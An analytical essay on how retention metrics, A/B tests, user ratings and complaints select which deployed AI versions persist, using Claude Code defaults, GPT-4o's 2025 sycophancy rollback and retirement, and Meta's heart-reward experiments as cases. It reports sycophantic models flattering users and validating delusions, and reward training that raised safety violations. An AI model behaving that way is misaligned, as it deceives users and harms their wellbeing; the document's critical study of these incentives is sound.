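# How incentives after release shape which AI systems persist and spread

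## What it means for deployment to select AI systems

After a company releases an AI system, people's decisions affect which versions spread and which disappear. Customers renew or cancel, the company changes settings and ships updates, public bodies sign contracts or let them lapse, and programmers copy setups that worked for somebody else. The reasons for these decisions may not match what the designers or safety testers wanted.

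Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, is a small example. Its users can set how long the model works on a problem before answering. More effort generally gives better output, but it takes longer and uses more of the user's usage allowance. In February 2026 the default was high effort, and some users complained that the model thought for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. On 4 March Anthropic changed the default to medium. It had found "slightly lower intelligence" at medium in internal tests, but much less waiting on most tasks, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users soon reported that the product felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to help people switch back, but most stayed on medium. On 7 April, after more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default.

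The model was the same throughout, yet for nearly five weeks most users had a different product because they did nothing. Inaction has a large effect on which version people use. Customers who do nothing at renewal time usually keep the existing version, while users who do nothing about a default or an automatic update get whatever the company shipped last.

Here, a *variant* is one version of a deployed system, including its model, instructions, permissions, price and interface. For example, Claude Code at high effort and Claude Code at medium effort are two variants that use the same model. A *selector* is the person, company, institution or market rule that determines which variants continue. *Selection pressure* is anything that makes some variants more likely than others to be kept, copied or expanded. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the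 term in a similar way.

Selectors can seldom observe the benefit they want, so they use a *proxy measure*, a quantity that is easy to record, such as ratings or return visits. One common proxy is *retention*, the share of users who still use a product after a given time. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives more weight to whether people leave having done what they came for than to time spent or clicks. The company says it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and it takes their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is a fair inference for many products, but it is still an inference, and return visits are far easier to count than finished tasks.

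A proxy such as the number of daily active users can determine which variant survives. OpenAI built a router into ChatGPT that sent harder questions to slower "reasoning" models, and in December 2025 it dropped the router for free users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a single unnamed source familiar with the matter, who said that the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes over a complex question. Cost was also a factor, since reasoning models are expensive to run and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the router raised their use among free users from under 1% to 7%.

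Companies have two further tools for turning users' behaviour into decisions. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly gives users different versions and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in retention must come from the versions, but the test does not show why one version kept more users. A *reward model* learns to predict how highly people will rate a response, and developers use its predictions to train or test another model.

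### Choosing, retraining and copying

Selection after release can work by three routes.

In the simplest form of selection, users and buyers choose among fixed systems, as when a hospital picks one of four products or a subscriber cancels. Only the number of people using each system changes. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) uses the term "subset selection" for rounds of pure elimination, such as bankruptcies in an industry. Each round reduces variety, so the process eventually stops unless something else supplies new variants.

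A company can also retrain a system on its users' behavior. It records ratings, complaints or abandoned conversations and uses them to train the next version, perhaps by first fitting a reward model to them. Users' reactions change the system without users being offered a choice between systems, and the company then releases the changed system to everyone, including people who reacted quite differently.

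Finally, others can copy a configuration that has done well. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a population of users who each start with a model and a general instruction for their AI assistant. Pairs of users tell each other which model and instruction they chose and how satisfied they are, and the less successful tend to imitate the more successful. They cannot pass on the strategy that the assistant follows, on the assumption that most users do not know it. If real users do not know it either, a setup can spread widely along with conduct that none of the people copying it has examined.

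Hodgson and Knudsen call selection through copying "generative selection". Because copies are imperfect, copying introduces new variation, so the process can continue indefinitely. Hodgson and Knudsen add that neither generative nor subset selection implies improvement. In practice, the routes combine. A company may retrain a model on user reactions, compare three candidates in an A/B test and release the winner, which competitors then imitate.

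### Lewontin's conditions

The vocabulary of selection comes from biology, and it is worth checking how much of the biology carries over. The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. In the wording now usual, they are:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ in some trait.
2. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in that trait.
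3. Differential propagation: members with different traits survive or reproduce at different rates.

Lewontin stressed that selection has few requirements. His principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. The principles don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. Similarly, one of two AI products can become the usual kind even if they don't compete for the same customers.

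In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) describes a population of two types in which one dies of disease at a higher rate and nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, but Godfrey-Smith thinks it largely right to say that this is not evolution by natural selection, and to treat such culling as one part of the full process. By that standard, customers who cancel subscriptions to one of two unchanging software products are selecting, but nothing has yet evolved. Retraining and copying supply the missing inheritance, since each new version keeps most of its predecessor's traits. Whether the result should be called evolution may also depend on who controls the copying, hence the distinction between a breeder scenario, where humans set the criteria, and an ecosystem scenario, where nobody does.

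### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to separate selection from every other source of change. Give each variant a number z for some trait, such as its score on a test. Let w be the number of successors it leaves for each present one, where a successor may be a copy or simply a user who stays. Let Δz be the difference between the trait of a variant and the trait of its successor. A bar marks an average over the population, Cov is the covariance and E is another way of writing an average. Then

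w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w,z) + E(wΔz).

The equation follows from weighting each variant by what it leaves behind, which makes the new average trait E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average z̄ and multiplying by w̄ gives E(wz) − w̄z̄ + E(wΔz). The first two terms are, by definition, the covariance of w and z.

The change in the average trait has two parts. The covariance measures selection and is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more successors. The other part is change in transmission, which is any change in the trait between a variant and its successor, whether by deliberate redesign or by accident. For example, on 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped an update to Claude Code that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after an idle hour. A bug caused it to keep clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive until a fix on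 10 April. This was a change in transmission because nobody had preferred a forgetful assistant.

Retraining on user reactions also counts as transmission if the unit is the version, even though users' preferences drive it. The same retraining counts as selection if the unit is the single response, because training reinforces the responses people liked. Anyone calculating how much of a change is due to selection and how much to transmission therefore has to choose the unit first.

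The equation is true by definition and forecasts nothing. Some critics call it vacuous for that reason, but Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, answers that it is useful because it gives a completely general definition of selection. He also points out that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of w on z. If every user of a product has the same version, the variance is zero, so users cannot select within that product, however strongly they feel, and can only complain or leave.

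Separating the two parts matters because they can have opposite effects. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers who learn songs from the generation before them. In one version, the singers of complicated songs attract the most pupils, but the pupils forget the surprising turns and replace them with more obvious ones. The songs become simpler over 20 generations, even though selection favours complexity throughout. An observer who saw only this trend would wrongly conclude that selection favoured simplicity.

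### Two versions and a year of cancellations

Suppose that versions A and B of an assistant each start with a million users, that nobody new joins and nobody switches, and that A keeps 90% of its users each week while B keeps 88%. After one week A has 900,000 users and B has 880,000, so A's share has risen from 50% to about 50.6%. After 52 weeks A's share is

0.90⁵² / (0.90⁵² + 0.88⁵²) ≈ 0.76.

A gap of two percentage points, which readers of a weekly report might dismiss as noise, has given A about 76% of the remaining users within a year. But only about 4,200 users remain with A and 1,300 with B. Even A has lost more than 99% of the users it started with.

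In this example, the trait is the score on a 100-question test, where A gets 80 right and B gets 90. In the first week, w̄ is 0.89 and the covariance of retention and test score is −0.05, so selection alone lowers the average score across users from 85 to about 84.94. If the company ships an update that week that adds one point to both versions, the transmission part is 0.89. The company then sees the average rise to about 85.94, even though the less accurate version now has a larger share of the remaining users.

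The 76% would be the same whatever made people stay, and whether A's users were better or worse off than B's. A may be faster or cheaper, it may flatter its users, or its cancellation page may be hard to find. Hodgson and Knudsen give the example of a reindeer herd, which a wolverine or an avalanche can thin. Survival rates alone do not show which of them did it, or whether the missing animals migrated.

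In *The Nature of Selection*, written around 1971 and published after his death, Price (1995) deliberately left preferences and decision-making out of his definition of selection so that one concept could cover crystals, words, firms and products. In one of his examples, a prospector picks samples for their visible gold and so also collects the silver that occurs with it. The silver content is a correlated trait, one that changes because it is linked to another trait under selection. Because the definition is so general, a finding of selection does not establish the cause or the benefit, and each has to be shown separately.

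Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen when people skip that work and make decisions by the proxy. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) notes in passing that optimising for a proxy can weaken the connection between the proxy and the purpose it stood for. Return visits may track usefulness quite well until a company uses them to choose between versions. The company then keeps both the versions that are more useful and those that bring people back for some other reason, and it cannot distinguish the two by counting visits.

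### Four questions for any case

It helps to compare episodes of selection by what varied, who chose, by what measure, and what pre-deployment assessment had shown. Assessment here means the testing and review that a developer or buyer carries out before a system or update reaches its general users.

The change of default in Claude Code is a fairly clear case of selection. The effort setting varied while the model stayed the same. Anthropic chose the setting twice, in March on the basis of waiting time, usage limits and test scores, and in April on the basis of customers' reports. Users also took part in the selection, weakly by leaving the setting alone and more forcefully by complaining. Earlier assessment had found the loss of quality, but Anthropic had judged it small enough to accept.

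The last answer can differ even within one product. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing before release had shown no loss of quality. When the company later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. In March, by contrast, the company had seen the problem in its tests but misjudged how much users would mind.

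## GPT-4o in ChatGPT: chosen for its appeal, rolled back, restored and retired

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Like Anthropic's 100-word limit, the update had done well in most of its tests and lasted only four days. OpenAI started to remove it on 28 April, after users complained that it praised them absurdly. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o itself in August 2025, brought it back within a week because of protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

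The fault in the April update was *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The two detailed accounts of how it reached users are OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and a New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had an interest in describing an honest mistake, and some of the newspaper's sources spoke anonymously, but the two accounts agree on the main steps.

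### What OpenAI trained GPT-4o on

Users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o from the start. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT users saw two responses side by side and picked the one they preferred. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these choices using a method staff called "local user preference optimization". Early versions that had a lot of this training did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. But people liked the model, so engineers kept relying on the same signals for later updates, even though some staff had warned against overusing them.

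The model was also a commercial success. It launched on 13 May 2024 and, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), stayed the default for 451 days, longer than any other since the original ChatGPT model. Wu quotes estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day of the announcement. Monthly mobile revenue passed $20 million for the first time that month. Launch publicity could account for much of this, since few first-day buyers can have known the model's conversational style.

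Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected because until then OpenAI had judged its work by whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

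### The added reward signal

For an update of this kind, OpenAI takes a base model and trains it to imitate a broad set of ideal responses. It then has the model answer prompts and scores the answers with several reward signals. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The resulting behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

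For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's responses. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also sometimes favour the more agreeable of two answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen while the primary signal stays exactly as it was. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.8. With the primary signal alone, the candid answer wins. If the thumbs signal gets a fifth of the total weight, the scores are

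candid: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64
flattering: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56

and the candid answer still wins. At two fifths of the weight the scores are 0.58 and 0.62, so training now makes flattery more likely. The order reverses when the thumbs signal passes one third.

OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them, and the same arithmetic suggests why this could mislead it. In the example, two new signals that favour flattery, each with a fifth of the weight, would look harmless when tested alone but would together reverse the order. OpenAI's early assessment was that its changes to how it used feedback, memory and recent data had each looked beneficial alone, but may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined. It had seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

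OpenAI's explanations differ in how much they blame user feedback. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The post-mortem a few days later blamed several changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that analyzed the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. All three accounts include feedback as a cause. Measuring how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed would require comparing the same update with and without them, and none of the accounts includes that comparison.

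### From many candidates to HH

OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update, each trained slightly differently, and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. The company then gave these to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

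The first cut could remove weak or unsafe versions, but it included no test for sycophancy, so the finalists could still differ in how sycophantic they were. OpenAI then used an A/B test to choose between them on measures that sycophancy can raise. This procedure could select a flattering model even if nobody at OpenAI wanted one.

HH also had to pass what the company calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

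OpenAI then put favourable numbers ahead of some testers' misgivings and finished the rollout on 25 April. Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The entry for that day in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describes subtle changes that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations, but does not mention the new feedback signal.

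### What each test could detect

OpenAI's post-mortem lists the checks it used at the time. They covered many things, but most were unrelated to flattery.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Loss of ability, and faults that the question sets happened to cover |
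| Expert spot checks | Impressions of staff who had talked with the model at length | Odd tone or manner, including sycophancy if a tester noticed it |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Dangerous help and bad answers to high-stakes questions |
| Frontier-risk tests, for potentially frontier models | Ability to assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Severe misuse |
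| Red teaming, for frontier models and risky new products | Attempts by people inside and outside the company to provoke harm | Known harms and some new ones |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Whether users liked a version and used it more |

Only the spot checks picked up the problem, and OpenAI had not asked the testers who did them to look for sycophancy. Some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not yet made this work part of its release process. It also tested for invented facts and deception, but used these tests more to track progress than to block a release.

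Testing for sycophancy was possible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, and sycophancy was already against OpenAI's own Model Spec. OpenAI had begun work on an evaluation but had not finished it.

Apart from the missing test, OpenAI also made a mistake in its reasoning. It treated the A/B result as evidence against the testers' worry that HH tried too hard to please. But a model with that fault would probably please users in a short trial. A good A/B result was therefore to be expected whether or not the testers were right, and should hardly have changed anyone's mind about sycophancy. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also promised sycophancy evaluations and, for some releases, an extra trial with volunteers.

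### Why complaints went against the A/B test

Users began complaining at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the reply was that it had potential. OpenAI watched the reactions for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

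Users preferred HH in the A/B test, but opposition from users then led to its removal. This complicates the simple explanation that people reward flattery and companies supply it. Experiments find that people often prefer flattering answers, but ChatGPT's most vocal users hated this version, and they had more influence that weekend than any retention figure.

Part of the explanation may be that the two groups of users were counted differently. An A/B test averages over everyone in it, so if 80% of users like a new version slightly more and 5% cannot stand it, the average may well go up. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so that 5% would be 25 million people, some with large audiences. People who strongly dislike a version complain in public, where journalists and the company's own staff see it, whereas a mild preference leads to a thumbs rating or an extra visit.

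People may also react differently to praise when they know that everybody is getting it. Someone in a small trial who is told that an idea is brilliant has little to compare the praise with. After the release, users could post their conversations, see that ChatGPT had called thousands of other people geniuses too, and test it with deliberately bad ideas. This explanation is conjecture, but the cereal cafe example suggests that people had started to test for the fault.

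In its first statement, OpenAI explained the backlash differently, saying it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". This is a poor explanation because the complaints came within two days, although flattery may well become tiresome over weeks. The published accounts don't include the size of HH's lead in the A/B test or the length of the trial, so it is hard to say more about why the results diverged.

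Complaints are a biased selection pressure because people can complain only about what they notice. HH's flattery was so blatant that it became a joke. A somewhat less flattering model might have kept the same users coming back without anyone posting about it.

### The version that OpenAI went back to

OpenAI restored the version from late March, which staff called GG, but that version had the problem too. Altman said on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates.

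OpenAI stopped at GG because that version had gains in maths, science and coding that the company did not want to lose by going back further. Choosing between finished versions could not combine the better coding with an older personality, so sycophancy stayed as a correlated trait, like the silver in Price's gold samples. Removing it would have taken new training, or at least new instructions.

OpenAI had received warnings about the model's effect on people before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, so the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

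Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in this period. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how often such crises happen or how many would have happened anyway, and the reporters do not link each one to a particular version. But they do show that the April complaints dealt with only the most visible form of the behaviour, and that a serious question remained about the rest.

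### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in users and removed GPT-4o for most users. The new model was less validating and more likely to push back against delusional thinking. In October, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and adapted its advice to the condition, but it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

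Many users wanted GPT-4o back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 13% of the posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described attachment to it as a companion. Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model. A Reddit user quoted by the programmer Simon Willison says that not everyone needs a model for professional coding, and that some people rely on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and emotional nuance.

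A small number of people may have done most of the posting. The 1,482 posts in Lai's sample came from 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. The sample leaves out other languages, other platforms and posts without the hashtag, so the protest certainly involved more than 381 people, but nobody could infer from the sample what the typical user wanted.

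OpenAI still gave way. On 12 August it put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users, and according to VentureBeat, Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again. OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering version in April after public complaints, but in August complaints led it to restore a model whose last few updates Altman himself had called sycophantic, even though experts considered its successor safer. Complaints push a company towards whatever a motivated group of users cares about, and people who feel attached to a model are likely to be motivated.

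*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) considers why companies may keep such systems for longer than is technically best. Neither point requires the model to aim to survive. If a trait makes people attached to a product, and attached people defend it, versions with that trait will tend to last longer. This worry can be overdone, because some of the protesters had an ordinary complaint about software. They had built their work around GPT-4o and lost it without notice.

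The protest also changed GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5. On 15 August OpenAI made it "warmer and more familiar", with small remarks such as "Good question", and said that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy over its previous personality. The release notes define sycophancy here as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". This is much narrower than the description in the May post-mortem, which also included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. If OpenAI's tests were sound, they suggest that flattery did not increase, but they may not have measured these other behaviours.

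### Code Orange

Paying users who selected GPT-4o after its return were no longer guaranteed to get it. In late September, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a conversation if it turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu counts these switches among the changes that kept the #keep4o campaign going.

From a sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. By mid-October Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and would let ChatGPT act more like a friend again for users who wanted it.

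In the same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

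The memo shows what staff knew they had to deliver, at a time when the head of the product had told them that the safer version was not winning people over. It does not show that OpenAI meant to give up safety for growth, because the 5% was one of several goals and a company can also gain users by making its product faster or more accurate.

In reply to such criticism, OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, repeated to the Times the company's argument that return visits are a sign of usefulness. In August 2025 OpenAI also took steps that a company interested only in time spent would avoid. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said it was working on measures of long-term usefulness instead of relying on whether people liked an answer in the moment.

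HH made users more likely to return daily in the A/B test, but OpenAI decided within days that it was a worse product. So on the company's own evidence, return visits can go up while the model gets worse for its users. A study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives another reason for caution about treating use as a sign of benefit. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although that may be because people in difficulty use ChatGPT more.

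In early December Altman declared another alert, this time a "code red". The AP, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that his memo called for more work on speed, reliability and personalisation, and for delays to other projects, including advertising. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that Altman also wanted "better use of user signals" and the top place on LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Tangermann takes the phrase about user signals to mean a return to training that makes models sycophantic. It could equally mean better filtering of those signals, and OpenAI by then had sycophancy tests that it had lacked in April.

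The company still missed its goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, and the rate at which subscribers left remained a problem, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), which cited the Journal.

### Faster answers

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI dropped its router for users on the free and low-cost Go plans. According to a single-source report, routing had reduced daily use, but it is hard to separate this explanation from cost. The router had also increased the use of reasoning models among Plus subscribers, from 7% to 24%, yet OpenAI kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers, who pay more. This is consistent with cost being the reason, but also with these subscribers being more willing to wait.

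OpenAI's release notes say the change was meant "to maximize choice", and the company told WIRED that feedback showed people on the two cheaper plans preferred the standard chat. They could still select reasoning manually, but many people never change a default, as with the effort setting in Claude Code, so the change probably reduced how much reasoning they got.

There is better evidence that OpenAI chose other settings for speed. In January 2026 it reduced the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2, its model at the time, because "we observed users prefer faster responses", according to the release notes. It made another small cut on 3 February, based on testing. The January change had also accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. OpenAI says that it looks for the best balance between quality and speed. Users notice a delay immediately but may never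 find out that more thinking time would have caught an error, so settings based on their observed preferences will probably favour speed.

The router also had a safety function: it sent conversations with signs of psychological distress to models that could handle them better. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued when it removed the router that this was no longer necessary because GPT-5.2 Instant, the new default for free users, scored better on safety benchmarks. If those scores hold up in real conversations, users lost little protection. But the example shows that a decision about waiting time can also be a decision about safety when the same feature affects both.

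### Retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The same percentage of the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries give for late 2025 would be 800,000 people, so the number depends on which users OpenAI was counting.

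The 0.1% figure is also a weaker measure of preference than it seems. People on the free plan were still users, but after August 2025 they could not choose GPT-4o. Subscribers had to pick it from a menu, and even then ChatGPT might switch them to another model in a sensitive conversation. OpenAI had made the model harder to get and then cited low use as a reason for removing it. Most subscribers could have picked GPT-4o and evidently did not, but the figure cannot show how many free users would have.

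Wu found 61,846 original posts with the campaign's hashtag between August 2025 and the end of March 2026, not counting replies and reposts. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and that they hoped it would die soon. This time the company did not reverse its decision to retire the model. Users received fifteen days' notice, which was more than they had received in August, though perhaps less than they understood by "plenty".

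Some access to GPT-4o continued after 13 February. Business and education customers could use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and programmers could still reach it through the API, which lets outside software use OpenAI's models. But on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT. The most recent fixed version still available dates from November 2024, Wu notes, before the updates that gave the model its later personality. The users who had campaigned for GPT-4o had therefore mostly got to know a different version from the one left for developers.

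Some of what these users liked about GPT-4o survived in later models. OpenAI wrote that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality, more support for creative work and more ways to adjust tone. Since December 2025, users have been able to set how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT is. In the Price equation, this is change in transmission, because OpenAI dropped GPT-4o but deliberately gave its successors some of the traits that had made people defend it.

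It is harder to tell whether sycophancy came with the warmth. The release notes for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 describe a more conversational tone but give no sycophancy scores. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a March 2026 clinical comparison of several GPT generations, notes that no earlier published study had measured the claims behind the #keep4o campaign, such as the complaint that newer models were cold. So for months, both the users who missed GPT-4o and the company that replaced it argued largely from impressions and internal tests.

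On 16 March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as openings like "You'll never believe". These phrases invite another message, so a company that cared only about the length of conversations would have kept them. OpenAI did not publish its reasons for the change or the effect on use.

### Advertising

On 9 February 2026, four days before GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with some logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the company extended them to 89 countries, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers to date and 1.2 billion weekly users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26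 New Countries* (2026) cites a forecast of $2.5 billion in booked advertising revenue for the year.

Each visit from a free user takes computing power that OpenAI has to pay for. Before February, the company's only direct way to recover that money from the user was to sell a subscription. Now it can also earn money from the visit itself by showing ads. This gives OpenAI a stronger reason to prefer versions that free users return to often, whatever brings them back. It also gives the company a reason to protect people's trust, because advertisers would get little from a chatbot that nobody believed.

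OpenAI has set limits on how advertising may affect ChatGPT. It says it generates answers independently of the ads and optimises them for what is most helpful, labels ads and keeps them apart from the answers, and never lets advertisers see users' conversations. At the start of the ad test, it also kept ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. If OpenAI keeps to these rules, an advertiser cannot buy a better mention in an answer. But the rules cover only individual answers and the ads next to them, not how OpenAI chooses between two candidate versions of a model when one brings free users back more often, which was the choice it faced with HH.

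## What users reward: heart reactions, ratings and experiments on flattery

Meta has published a comparison for its own chatbot, Meta AI, of the kind missing for OpenAI's April 2025 update. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a language model that differed only in how strongly training rewarded responses that users were likely to love, then tested all three on real users.

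### Training on hearts

People who use Meta AI can press and hold a response to give it a heart, and they do this for about 0.1% of messages. Hearts are most common when people are bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. People also often give one to end a conversation warmly.

Users have not yet reacted to the new responses a model produces during training, so Han and colleagues needed a reward model to predict their reactions. They gathered a million past responses, chosen so that a tenth had received a heart, and trained a small model to predict which ones had. Given one response with a heart and one without, it ranked the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style.

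Han and colleagues then trained a larger model with separate rewards for safety, predicted hearts, and helpfulness as judged by expert annotators. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training reinforced the one that scored best. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then ran an A/B test in which each version answered at least a million prompts.

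| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, these gains are small in absolute terms. Per million messages, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The size of the moderate version's gain is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. The evidence for the aggressive version's gain is much stronger.

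Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. The helpfulness model was trained on pairs of answers, and in such models (Bradley–Terry models) an answer that scores d points higher than another should be preferred with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). If the published scores are on that scale, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. This loss is modest, but a company would be unlikely to choose it deliberately.

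Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version, or about one more unsafe answer for every 70 prompts designed to provoke one. Tripling the weight on hearts did not raise violations further, so chance may explain part of the rise. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts went up by as much as 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with their figures for the aggressive version.

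### Refusals and farewells

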